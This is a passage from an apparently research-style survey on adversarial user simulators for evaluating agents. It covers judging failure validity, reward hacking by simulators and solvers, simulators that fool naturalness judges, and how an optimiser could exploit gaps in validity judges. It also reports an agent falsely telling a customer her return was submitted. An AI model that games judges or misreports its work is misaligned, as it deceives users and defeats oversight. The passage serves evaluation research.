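| Type of failure | Original reward | Extra reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

An adversary rewarded for variety found 25 failures. Ten might point to faults in the driving system, but pedestrians still caused the other 15. A simulated customer rewarded for variety could likewise find many different ways to make a task impossible.

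In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues changed what counted as a failure. The adversary got credit for a crash only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a set share of the time. These formal rules define how a vehicle must respond when the distance to someone else becomes unsafe.

Corso and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences of events from each trained adversary and kept those that ended in a crash. The car was not at fault in most crashes under the original reward, but under the new reward it broke the rules in every crash, usually for more than a quarter of the simulation. In one example, sensor errors led the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

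The new reward required the car to be at fault, so this result doesn't independently confirm that the rules assign blame correctly, but it does show that the adversary could find avoidable crashes once unavoidable ones earned nothing. The approach is harder to apply to conversation because the driving rules rely on measurable distances, speeds and braking forces, and no comparable formula determines when a customer has been unreasonable.

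### Language models that set tasks

In Language Self-Play, Kuba and colleagues had a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 both set tasks and solve them. The model answers each task several times, and a separate reward model scores the answers. The task-setter's reward is the negative of the average score. In this zero-sum version, the main restraint on the task-setter, besides the drift penalty, is an instruction to write a valid task that a language model could carry out.

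Kuba and colleagues report that some runs eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense", but they don't report how many did or what the task-setter was writing when it happened. The exploit they describe came from the solver, which learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help, because this raised its score from one particular reward model. That is evidence of a solver exploiting a weak judge, not of a task-setter making requests impossible.

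To prevent this, they had the original model rate each exchange out of seven. Two points depend on the request: whether the task is identifiable, and whether the request is clear, specific and well structured. The other five depend on the answer. Both players receive this score on top of their usual reward, so the task-setter's reward becomes:

average quality score − average reward-model score

The task-setter now loses something when the answers are poor, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues found that training could continue more or less indefinitely with this change.

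None of the seven points depends on whether the task is possible. One published request, from iteration 1,000, was for a working submarine that can dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. Another, from iteration 1,500, was for a new programming language that compiles and runs, written in under 1,000 characters. The solver called both extremely difficult, "if not impossible", and then attempted them. Both are clear and specific, so each could earn full marks as a request. Kuba and colleagues don't state whether these requests came from the version with the quality score, and a few examples aren't enough to tell how common such requests were.

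The quality score had a modest effect on the solver. Kuba and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. When training started from the original model, the solver trained with the quality score won 40.6% of comparisons, and the one trained without it won 40.1%. They also started from a model that ordinary reinforcement learning had already improved to a 40.9% win rate. Self-play raised that rate to 43.1% with the quality score but lowered it to 40.0% without it.

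Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, included safeguards from the start. Their task-setter's reward for a correctly formatted request is:

max(0, 1 − average judge score − repetition penalty)

The repetition penalty grows with the share of the batch that closely resembles the request. A badly formatted request receives a reward of −1 or less. But the format check only tests whether the request is between the right tags, so an impossible request can pass it and receive close to the maximum reward.

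Another safeguard protects the solver. Chu and colleagues train it only on the requests whose answers received the most widely spread scores. If every answer to an impossible request scores equally badly, they discard the request. But this selection doesn't affect the task-setter's reward, so it can still be rewarded for writing such requests.

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while two earlier self-play systems peaked after two. Chu and colleagues credit this mainly to training the judge alongside the other two models. With a fixed judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds but did not collapse. They didn't test J-Zero without the repetition penalty or the format check, so it is unknown how much those safeguards helped. The task-setter also trained for only five steps per round, which gave it little time to drift.

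One of their measurements gives indirect evidence about whether the requests were impossible. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the solver's answers with the task-setter's own answers to the same requests. The solver won 87.9% of these comparisons at first but only about 66% later. Chu and colleagues attribute the decline to harder requests that both models struggled with. Impossible requests would also narrow the gap between the two models. But late in training, answers built up from smaller subtasks beat the solver's ordinary answers about 70 to 80% of the time, so better answers were still possible for many requests.

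*DUEL* (2026) restricts the tasks that the task-setter can write. The task-setter writes a true claim about an image and a false one that differs from it as little as possible, and the solver has to judge each claim. Every claim then has a correct answer, provided that the task-setter's labels are right. If the change were so small that the "false" claim was still true, a solver that correctly called it true would be marked wrong.

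These systems use language, as simulated customers do, but their task-setters write only one message, so they can't withhold a fact when the solver asks for it, contradict an earlier message or end the conversation early. In Language Self-Play and J-Zero, a learned judge also scores the answers, so the solver can raise its score without doing better work. Scoring by database comparison would rule out the Python trick, but not impossible tasks.

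Automated red-teaming, where one model writes prompts meant to draw harmful output from another, can fail in a different way. An adversary rewarded only for success may keep producing close variants of a few prompts, and its text can become unreadable unless the reward also favors readable text. Such prompts can still reveal a real fault, because the target model did produce the harmful output, but developers learn little more from hundreds of near copies than from one.

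### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries to beat simulated robots at simple sports. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had already trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers stopped the runner from learning further and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. They rewarded the blocker only for winning and didn't require it to move like a normal player.

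The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. Strange behaviour alone didn't explain this, because blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1%.

Gleave and colleagues then tested a runner that couldn't see where the blocker was, and another that they had retrained against both blockers.

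| Runner | Games won by normal blocker | Games won by fallen blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see the blocker | 78% | about 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% |

The runner that couldn't see the blocker did worse against a normal opponent but almost never lost to the fallen one. The fallen blocker therefore won because the sight of it disrupted the original runner's movements, not because it was in the way.

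Retraining protected the runner against this blocker. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new blockers against the retrained runners, those blockers won at least as often as the first one had. They also lay on the ground, but won by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues take this change as a sign that repeated retraining might eventually protect against a range of adversaries.

The rules of the game also shaped what the adversaries learned. In sumo, a player who falls over loses, so the adversary couldn't win by lying down. It knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One opponent fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other opponents, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal players did.

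The fallen blocker caused real failures, even though it looks as absurd as a customer who talks nonsense. It was still pursuing its assigned goal of stopping the runner, and a better runner could have won. By contrast, no agent could succeed in a maze with no path to the goal. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, which recommends failure-seeking adversaries for testing robots, makes a similar distinction. It describes objects that a robot can't pick up at all as "not that interesting", but also lists objects that the robot drops because its grip is too weak.

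A simulated customer could cause the same kind of real but unnatural failure. Suppose it adds an odd phrase to every message, and the phrase leads the agent to skip a tool call. If the customer still provides every necessary fact and wants the exchange, the agent is at fault, even though no real customer would write that way. A validity check that requires natural behaviour, as StressSim's does, could discard this conversation. Discarding it makes sense when estimating how often an agent will fail ordinary customers, but a developer looking for faults would miss a real one.

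## How can an invalid failure be told from a real one?

A failure is invalid if no agent could have avoided it, so the best evidence that a failure was real is an agent that succeeded with the same simulated user. Without such an agent, researchers have to look at how other agents perform with the user, what the database shows, or how reviewers judge the user's behaviour.

### Showing that an agent could have succeeded

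Benchmark builders often check that a task is solvable before any simulated user takes part. For the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, a program sets up a fault, applies the stored repair steps, and confirms that the fault disappears only after the last step. For the banking tasks that *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds to the same family of benchmarks, reviewers worked through at least one correct solution to each task. In *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model attempted each newly generated task once, without a conversation. *ARGUS* kept a task only if this attempt produced the right final database and a second model found nothing wrong with the task.

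These checks catch broken tasks but not obstructive users, who can make a sound task impossible.

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks from their τ²-Bench in two easier modes. In one, the agent receives a summary of the problem and operates the customer's phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 18 percentage points higher this way than when it had to guide a simulated customer. In the other, the agent receives the full list of correct tool calls but still has to get the customer to carry out some of them. If an agent fails even with this list, the problem probably lies in the conversation, but it could still be the agent's fault for explaining the steps badly.

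A similar test would work for an adversarial user. A strong agent would receive the user's hidden goal and attempt the task with that user. If it succeeded, the task was possible with that user. Sharma and colleagues don't report such a test of StressSim, their prompt-search system, but their repeated attempts provide some of the same evidence.

For five conversations per task, they calculated:

pass@4 = 1 − (ways to choose 4 failures) / (ways to choose any 4 conversations)

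A task's pass@4 score is 0 if the agent failed all five times, 0.8 if it succeeded once, and 1 if it succeeded more than once. With StressSim on retail, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a pass@4 of 0.668, so it solved at least 34 of the 50 tasks at least once, even though its pass^4 was only 0.100.

Some tasks could still have become impossible with StressSim. Gemini's pass@4 was 0.788 with the ordinary customer, and the published averages imply that it failed all five attempts at 9 or 10 tasks with that customer and at 14 to 16 with StressSim. A reviewer looking for impossible users should start with the tasks that Gemini solved only with the ordinary customer. Kimi K2.6's results leave more doubt about whether the tasks stayed possible, because its pass@4 fell from 0.840 to 0.592 and it failed every attempt at 10 or more additional tasks.

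The evidence from MultiWOZ, the travel benchmark, is more reassuring. Gemini's pass^4 fell there too, but its pass@4 rose from 0.944 to 0.980. All three agents had a pass@4 of 0.980 with StressSim, so each agent had at most one task that it failed on all five attempts.

Five failures don't prove that a task is impossible. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time.

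One success also does not show that the other conversations were fair, because the simulated customer can behave differently each time. Suppose the customer provides identification in only one in four conversations, at random. A perfect agent would then average about 0.68 on pass@4 and about 0.004 on pass^4, much like an imperfect agent with a hard but fair customer. Sharma and colleagues' check for missing information should detect this customer, but pass@4 alone would not.

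A researcher could test a failed conversation by restarting it just before it went wrong and letting a stronger agent continue. If the stronger agent succeeded, that would show that the original agent could have avoided the failure.

### Trying the same user on other agents

A simulated user who makes success impossible should defeat every agent, while one who exploits a particular agent's habits should cause fewer failures in others. Sharma and colleagues tested this by using instructions that StressSim had tuned against one agent on a different agent. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the retail tasks.

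| Agent the customer was tuned against | Average solve rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary customer) | 0.480 | 0.704 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.488 | 0.736 | 0.264 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.524 | 0.696 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.332 | 0.632 | 0.112 |

The customers tuned against the two smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The ones tuned against Gemini lowered Gemini's solve rate by about 20 percentage points. If they had done this by withholding their names or never confirming an order, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed more often too. Most of Gemini's additional failures therefore probably came from weaknesses that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't share.

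This isn't proof, because Sharma and colleagues transferred only the instructions, and the simulated customer wrote new messages in response to GPT-5.6 Sol. An instruction might lead the customer to stop cooperating whenever an agent asks for confirmation twice. An agent that asks only once would then succeed, and the comparison would make an agent that asks twice look weak, although asking twice is hardly a fault.

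The transfer test also leaves out the customers who were hardest for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sharma and colleagues report no results for them with any other agent. StressSim could clearly find difficult customers for a stronger model, but we can't use the transfer test to judge whether those customers were fair.

If a simulated customer defeats several agents, the cause may be a weakness the agents share. Customers tuned against GPT-5.4-nano also lowered Gemini's pass^4, from 0.320 to 0.184. Gemini's pass@4 with these customers was still 0.668, so it again solved most of the tasks at least once.

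### Comparing the user's verdict with the database

If the simulated user decides whether the agent succeeded, a researcher can catch false denials by comparing the verdict with the database.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured how often satisfaction and success diverge. Three people read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers from τ²-Bench's retail and airline tasks, and rated satisfaction out of seven without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. Of the 40 conversations rated 5 or higher, 23 (57.5%) had failed, close to the overall failure rate of 57.3%.

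| Rating | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (5 or higher) | 17 | 23 |
| Not satisfied (below 5) | 47 | 63 |

Agents had succeeded in about 43% of conversations in both rows, so the ratings provided no information about success.

A customer can be satisfied even when the task has failed. Kimi K2.6 told a StressSim customer that it had submitted her return when it hadn't, and she had no way of knowing.

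The 47 conversations with a finished task and a low rating matter more for adversarial users, because all 47 would have counted as failures if ratings had decided the result. A simulator rewarded for failure could rate every conversation badly to get this outcome.

A low rating isn't necessarily dishonest, though. A customer may be unhappy because the agent was slow or the shop's policy was strict. The raters in this study were also outside readers with nothing to gain from a low score. Researchers should treat "I'm not happy" differently from "my order hasn't changed", because they can check only the second against the database.

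Ratings can also depend on the customer's personality. Bodhwani and colleagues found that agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers, but a language model's average satisfaction ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points.

A database comparison prevents false verdicts from deciding the result, but it doesn't show who caused a wrong entry. In one τ-Knowledge task, a customer says the bank has approved all their disputed transactions and asks for the money. The system has just shown the agent that a dispute is still under review, but many agents credit the customer anyway. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of agent failures to this kind of misplaced trust, and the agent could have avoided these failures by checking.

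Logs of how conversations end can help detect stalling. In Bodhwani and colleagues' larger set of 1,485 failures, only 3.5% had been cut short. If many more conversations started hitting the length limit as a simulator trained, researchers would have reason to suspect that it was using up the agent's turns.

### What reviewers find in ordinary simulators

Reviewers can look for errors by the simulated user that a database comparison misses. Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each conversation alongside the user's private instructions and the record of tool calls. They called an error task-critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and task-benign if the agent could still complete it. A request that contradicted the user's goal was one kind of task-critical error.

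Shi and colleagues used much the same definition, with examples such as invented identity details and contradictory requirements. Their annotators found task-critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

None of these simulators was rewarded for making agents fail, so their error rates are a baseline for adversarial ones. How much an error rate matters also depends on how often the agent fails. If user errors spoil 10% of conversations and the agent fails 20% of the time, those errors could explain up to half of its failures. The last column below shows this maximum share, using GPT-4.1's failure rate for the τ²-Bench tasks.

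| Tasks | Conversations with a task-critical error | Agent's failure rate | Largest share of failures explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 13 of 100 | 44% | 30% |
| Retail | 6 of 50 | 26% | 46% |
| Telecom | 3 of 50 | 66% | 9% |
| Banking (τ-Knowledge) | 4 of 194 | Over 60% | About 3% |

These are upper limits, because the agent might have failed some of the affected conversations anyway. The failure rates also come from the full benchmarks, not just the conversations the annotators read. Still, user errors could matter far more in retail than in banking.

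The retail sample is too small to reveal a modest increase. Six errors in 50 conversations are consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 24%. Researchers would need to review about 160 conversations with each kind of user to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 24%.

Real customers sometimes cause tasks to fail, so a realistic simulator should too. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulated conversations with 483 in which people played τ²-Bench customers. With help from a language model, they attributed each failure to the agent, the user or the environment. For the benchmark's ordinary simulator, the share of failures attributed to the user was within 8 to 14 percentage points of the share in the human conversations, depending on which model played the user. For one simulator with generated personas, the gap reached 67 points.

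When a person and a simulated user both failed the same task, the causes often differed, with agreement scores of 0.20 to 0.38 out of 1. A human failure on the same task is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong in the simulated one.

Reviewers must judge what a better agent could have done without seeing it try. They may also miss patterns that appear only across many conversations, such as a customer who refuses to confirm one order in four. Model judges can review enough conversations to find such patterns, but they have their own weaknesses.

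### Separating the user's behaviour from the result

Zheng and colleagues used a language model to judge simulated users on 12 criteria, including not inventing facts, understanding the goal and not leaving too early. A user had to meet all 12 to pass. Pairing the user's pass or fail with the agent's gives four combinations, three of which they named.

| | User met every criterion | User broke at least one |
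|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | Genuine success | Illusory success |
| Agent failed | Unfair failure | No name |

"Unfair failure" is a misleading name for failures in which the user behaved well, because these are the ones most likely to be the agent's fault. A failure is more likely to be invalid when the user has broken a rule.

Zheng and colleagues focused on illusory successes. These made up 48.1% to 60.6% of all successes with the five existing simulation methods they tested, and 33.6% with ARGUS, their own simulator.

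Many came from users who made the task too easy. In one example, a customer was supposed to ask for an expensive hotel in the city centre and choose the cheapest only if several remained. When the agent offered two hotels, the customer immediately picked the cheaper one. This happened to be the right hotel, so the agent passed without having to handle the customer's full preferences.

Simulator errors make failures harder to interpret. On retail tasks, the standard simulator broke a constraint in 44.8% of conversations, for example by revealing information too early. Errors like that usually help the agent, so if the agent fails anyway, the error may be unrelated to the failure.

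Zheng and colleagues suggest testing agents only on conversations in which the user met every criterion. This would remove many invalid failures, but also real ones in which the user made an unrelated mistake.

### Working through one failed conversation

The StressSim conversation in which GPT-5.4-nano moved a Sunday restaurant booking to Monday shows how to use these tests together. The customer had asked about a time on Monday without saying that she meant a train. The agent moved her booking to 17:00 and, after she explained which train she wanted, booked six seats to London for the same time.

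The database comparison fails because the Sunday booking is gone. The customer never complains, so this isn't a false denial. The agent might have passed if the result had depended on her satisfaction.

The next step is to check whether she abandoned her goal or withheld information. She had already given the restaurant, day, time and party size, and the agent had confirmed the booking. She never asked to change it.

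The conversation went wrong when the agent assumed that Monday referred to the restaurant instead of asking the user what she meant. Her next message named Cambridge and London King's Cross, so the agent could then have realised its mistake and offered to restore the Sunday booking.

The repeated attempts support this reading. With StressSim, GPT-5.4-nano completed at least 49 of the 50 MultiWOZ tasks at least once in five attempts, so it very probably completed this task in another conversation.

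The customer also made a mistake by leaving without a table on Sunday, because her instructions told her to finish only when her goals were complete. Under Zheng and colleagues' criteria, she would probably fail for leaving too early, and their stricter test would exclude the conversation. But she left after the agent had moved the booking and missed its chance to correct the error. Her leaving made a correction less likely but didn't cause the error, so this is a real agent failure.

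If the agent had asked the user what she meant and she had insisted on moving the restaurant booking to Monday, the agent would have had no reason to keep the Sunday table, and the failure would have been invalid rather than real.

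## Can the simulator game the validity check as well?

The simulator can also earn reward by passing a validity check without meeting the standard the check is meant to enforce. No published experiment shows a user simulator doing this while also earning reward for the agent's failure. But simulators trained to sound human have fooled the models that judged them, and existing checks miss some serious misbehaviour even by simulated users that were not optimised to pass them.

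### When an invalid user earns more

In the StressSim search run by Sharma and colleagues, a valid user who leaves the agent completing a share f of the sub-tasks scores −f, and any conversation the judges reject loses a further β. Suppose an invalid user stops the agent from completing anything, and the judges catch this with probability d. The invalid user scores 0 if the judges miss it and −β if they catch it, which averages −βd. It therefore beats the valid user whenever:

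βd < f, or equivalently d < f / β

Other systems multiply the reward by a quality score, as Bailey and colleagues did with their Guide. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* introduces UserLM-2.0, a simulator whose reward is quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination), so a conversation that fails the quality check receives no reward. If StressSim's reward were the share of sub-tasks left undone, multiplied by 1 when the conversation was judged valid and 0 when it was not, a valid user would receive 1 − f on average and an invalid one 1 − d. An invalid user would therefore receive a higher average reward whenever d was below f.

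The table shows the catch rate that the judges must exceed to make invalid behaviour unprofitable.

| Share the agent completes with a valid user (f) | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | Multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 8% | 4% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 16% | 8% | 80% |

Multiplying needs a much better judge, because the lowest reward an invalid user can get is zero. But in GRPO, a large subtracted penalty can shrink the differences between valid users' advantages. For example, suppose the agent completes 60%, 40% and 20% of the sub-tasks with three valid users, and the judges catch a fourth user in the group misbehaving. With β at 5, the valid conversations get advantages of 0.48, 0.58 and 0.68, so training hardly favours the hardest user over the easiest. With a multiplied reward, they get −0.17, 0.51 and 1.18. StressSim avoids this problem because its search only ranks instructions.

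Both rows of the table assume that the judges catch every kind of invalid behaviour equally often. But a judge that catches 95% of invalid conversations might miss the other 5% because it never catches one particular kind. For that kind, d is zero, so no penalty is large enough to discourage it.

An invalid user can also pass by luck, because StressSim's search tries each instruction only once. If the search tries five invalid instructions and the judges catch each with 90% probability, at least one gets through 41% of the time. The judges would then reject most of that instruction's later test conversations, which would expose it. StressSim's customers passed at least 90% of first attempts in every main experiment, so such luck probably explains little. A flaw that the judges consistently miss would not lower this pass rate.

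### How StressSim's judges compared with people

Sharma and colleagues checked their judges on 100 conversations, about half of which the judges had rejected. Two human annotators labelled each conversation using the same criteria. The judges' agreement with the two annotators on overall validity was κ = 0.679 and 0.840, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.839.

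The judges' agreement with the two annotators on whether the user had given the needed information was only κ = 0.343 and 0.736. These figures are low partly because information was rarely missing. The judges and the first annotator agreed on 90 of the 100 conversations, but they would have agreed on about 85 by chance. The judges rejected 13 conversations for missing information. The first annotator agreed with 3 of those rejections, and the second with 8.

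The more important errors for an adversary are the ones the judges missed. The published rates imply these counts:

| Problem with the user | Missed by the judges, according to annotator 1 | Missed by the judges, according to annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem that made the conversation invalid | 5 of 43 | 3 of 47 |
| Didn't pursue the goal | 6 of 32 | 2 of 30 |
| Blocked progress | 1 of 24 | 2 of 27 |
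| Didn't give the needed information | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 |

These catch rates are far above the 8% needed in the example with β at 5, so the penalty is ample against ordinary errors. The information check caught 8 out of 8, which is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 63%.

The judges tend to reject too much, which Sharma and colleagues call the safer direction because it lets fewer invalid conversations count as successful attacks. But during a search, false alarms make valid users less rewarding. If the judges wrongly reject a valid user with probability e, the catch rate they need rises from f / β to f / β + e. With f at 0.4 and β at 5, a false-alarm rate of 10% would raise it from 8% to 18%. StressSim's false-alarm rate is probably lower.

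The published instructions to the judges contain a more worrying gap. The judge that decides whether the customer is pursuing the assigned goal receives only the conversation, not the goal, so a customer who consistently pursued the wrong goal could look sincere. The other judge has a list of facts the customer must convey, but it credits each fact as soon as the customer states it. If a customer stated the right facts and later chose the wrong item, only the first judge could object. In the conversation about the broken office chair, for example, whether the customer had abandoned her goal depends on private instructions that the first judge didn't have.

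Sharma and colleagues warn that their method could become vulnerable to reward hacking if a model judged whether the task succeeded. Models already judge whether the simulated user is valid, and that verdict is also part of the score.

### Why a random sample isn't enough

The judges accepted 51 of the 100 sampled conversations. One annotator considered 5 of those invalid, and the other considered 3 invalid. If StressSim's test conversations had the same error rate, between 6% and 10% of them would be invalid. That could explain at most about half of the 20-point drop in Gemini 3.8 Flash's solve rate on the retail tasks.

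But a search favors conversations with high scores. Suppose 1% of the conversations it tries exploit a gap in the judges and keep the agent from completing anything. A random sample of 51 accepted conversations would have a 60% chance of containing none of these. If a search tried 20 conversations, any of these it found would score 0, the highest score available, so the exploit could end up in about 18% of the instructions the search selects. Rewriting the best instructions could spread it further.

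First-attempt validity can't show whether the simulator is gaming the validity check, because it relies on the same judges that the search is optimized to satisfy. A simulated customer that exploited a gap in the judges' checks in every conversation would score 100%. The penalty sweep has the same limit. A better test would have people label conversations from the finished adversary, especially those the agent failed, and compare what the judges missed there with what they missed on ordinary users.

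Small samples can mislead even without an adversary. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned on 15 directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time. In the same project, an agent raised its score by adopting wording that the judge scored higher, without getting better at identifying defects.

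### Simulators that learned to fool a judge

UserLM-2.0 is the clearest example of a user simulator gaming a check. Its training rewarded it for conveying its goal, ending at the right time and sounding like a real person, but not for making the agent fail. A discriminator, a small model trained to guess whether a user's messages came from a person or a simulator, scored how natural it sounded.

In early experiments, the discriminator stayed fixed. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was earning the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. To counter this, the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on real conversations and the simulator's output, half of which was recent.

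They then compared several rewards by testing the finished simulators against three other detectors. A conversation passed if at least one detector scored it as more likely to be real than simulated.

| Naturalness reward | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% |
| Language model giving a score from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Language model comparing the conversation with a real one | 24.5% |
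| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

The fixed discriminator and both language-model judges made the simulator less natural than it would have been without a naturalness reward. A validity check can also do harm if the simulator learns to exploit its quirks.

Retraining the discriminator helped a great deal, but it didn't make the simulator hard to detect. Before reinforcement learning, 68.2% of the simulator's conversations already passed, and training with the retrained discriminator raised that by less than four points. A new detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave the simulator's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real. The equivalent figure before reinforcement learning was 25.3%, so the simulator had apparently replaced old giveaways with new ones.

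The method also needs many real conversations for comparison. No such supply exists for a check on obstruction or false denials, so people would have to keep labelling new examples as the simulator changed.

The researchers also gave the simulator a vaguer version of the goal than the one the judge used, so that it couldn't get a full coverage score just by copying out its instructions. It had to work out the missing details itself.

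*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports similar behaviour with a small language model as the judge. The trained simulators wrote very long replies, repeated recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger model that the researchers hadn't used in training. A second judge kept out of training can therefore reveal that a simulator has learned to exploit the first, although both judges may miss some of the same tricks.

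A judge can even rate a simulated reply as more human than the real one. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare the two on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant that the simulated reply was much more likely to be the human's. In preliminary runs, the simulator learned to look more human than real people, so Wang and colleagues stopped increasing the reward above a score of 5. This removes the incentive to exaggerate further, but a simulator can still reach 5 by exploiting the judge. In chat conversations, people also picked the trained simulator's reply over the real person's 57% of the time.

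### Breaking the user on purpose

Another way to test a check is to give it simulated users with known faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like apps, games and documents. A language model replayed each session as the user, once normally and once with a planted defect, with the same agent both times. The paper then applies measures from three earlier evaluation suites: SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together.

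A defect counted as caught if at least one measure in a suite gave the defective users reliably lower scores on average. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten defects, and VISTA caught five.

| Planted defect | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Forgets its requirements | Missed | Missed | Caught |
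| Leaves too early | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Stays dissatisfied when the work meets its requirements | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Approves broken work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Writes in a different style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Switches language | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Debugs the agent's work | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| States every requirement at the start | Caught | Caught | Caught |

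The permanently dissatisfied user is the closest of these to a user who denies that finished work was done. All three suites detected this defect, but only on average. The best measure in each suite scored the normal user higher in 63% to 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A simulator could also hide the defect by showing it in only a few conversations. SWE-Together's best measure ranked a clean set of 100 conversations above a contaminated set 98% of the time when half of the contaminated set had the defect, but only 67% of the time when one in ten did.

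Leaving too early is a more direct way to make an agent fail. When Zhou and colleagues combined each suite's measures into a single score, all three scores were higher for users who left early than for normal users. SWE-Together's measures, for example, reward users for making fewer corrections, and users who leave early make fewer. An adversary trained against any of these combined scores would get more reward for leaving early, even before counting the reward for the agent's failure. The combined scores were also higher for users who approved broken work, though that makes an agent look better.

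A suite can also miss a change of goal when no defect was planted. One real user wanted a video channel about alternate history, but the simulated version chose internet mysteries and used that theme for the name, logo and banner. The simulated user still got the maximum score on both VISTA's measure of goal consistency and SWE-Together's measure of remembered intentions.

A training system needs to filter individual conversations, which is much harder than detecting a defect on average. Zhou and colleagues pooled five defects and set each measure's threshold so that 5% of defective conversations passed. The best measure from each earlier suite kept only 5% or 6% of the normal conversations, about the same share as a random filter. Zhou and colleagues' own best measure kept 10%.

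Their new suite caught all ten defects, but they designed it in response to gaps that these same defects had revealed, so it could still miss others. Two human reviewers did little better than chance at picking the defective conversation from each pair. With half credit for "unsure", they scored 56% overall and 51% for both the dissatisfied user and the one who left early.

The researchers instructed these users to misbehave, so none of them had learned to evade a check. The results show which gaps an optimiser could find, but StressSim's judges differ from these suites and may have different gaps.

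### Comparing what the user says with what it did

A program can detect some misbehaviour from the log, without a judge. In the telecom tasks, for example, it can check whether the user operated its phone as the agent needed. Jain and Sandhu caught 54 telecom users skipping a required action by this method, and 23 of them had passed all of the judge's criteria. In 20 of the 54 conversations, the judge had applied a criterion directly about that kind of conduct and still passed the user.

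One of their telecom conversations shows how a judge could make this mistake. The simulated user says that it is turning off airplane mode and that it has waited a moment, which sounds cooperative, but it never calls the tool.

The judge found some fault with the other 31 users, so it caught at most 57% of skipped actions. If skipping an action always made the agent fail, skipping would still lower the simulator's average reward under StressSim's penalty of 5. Under a multiplied reward, it wouldn't if the agent completed 80% of its sub-tasks with a valid user, because the judge would then need to catch more than 80% of skipped actions.

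Training could also lower the catch rate. The 23 conversations that got past the judge would earn the full reward, so GRPO would make their wording more common and the wording that gave the other users away rarer. Changes in wording wouldn't affect a program that reads the log. But checking the log wouldn't work for a customer who keeps finding new questions to ask before confirming an order, because a judge still has to decide when the questions stop being cautious and become obstructive.

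## What does an agent learn from training against invalid users?

Because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, an agent trained against invalid users learns whatever the higher-reward attempts had in common. That might be giving up early, skipping an identity check or granting a refund that the policy forbids.

Most relevant experiments trained models on coding or mathematics with wrong tests or unreliable checks. They show how the training signal behaves, but applying their results to simulated customers requires inference.

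### Failing every time

If a simulated customer refuses to identify themselves in all eight conversations of a group, every conversation gets a reward of 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. If a quarter of the training tasks have a customer like this, a quarter of the conversations are wasted.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for how GRPO changes an agent's chance of success over time. An agent that starts with no chance of success stays at zero, because there are no successes for training to make more common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of reward errors, points out that groups with equal rewards are common even when the verifier is correct. Some training methods discard these groups, but only after the developer has paid to run the conversations.

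An impossible user can also teach the agent to give up if the reward depends on anything besides success. In an invented example, the reward subtracts 0.01 per turn, and the agent has four conversations with the same uncooperative customer. The table compares the agent's advantages when all four fail with its advantages when the 20-turn conversation succeeds.

| Length of conversation | Reward if all fail | Advantage if all fail | Reward if one succeeds | Advantage if one succeeds |
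|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 turns | −0.06 | +1.22 | −0.06 | −0.33 |
| 12 turns | −0.12 | +0.56 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
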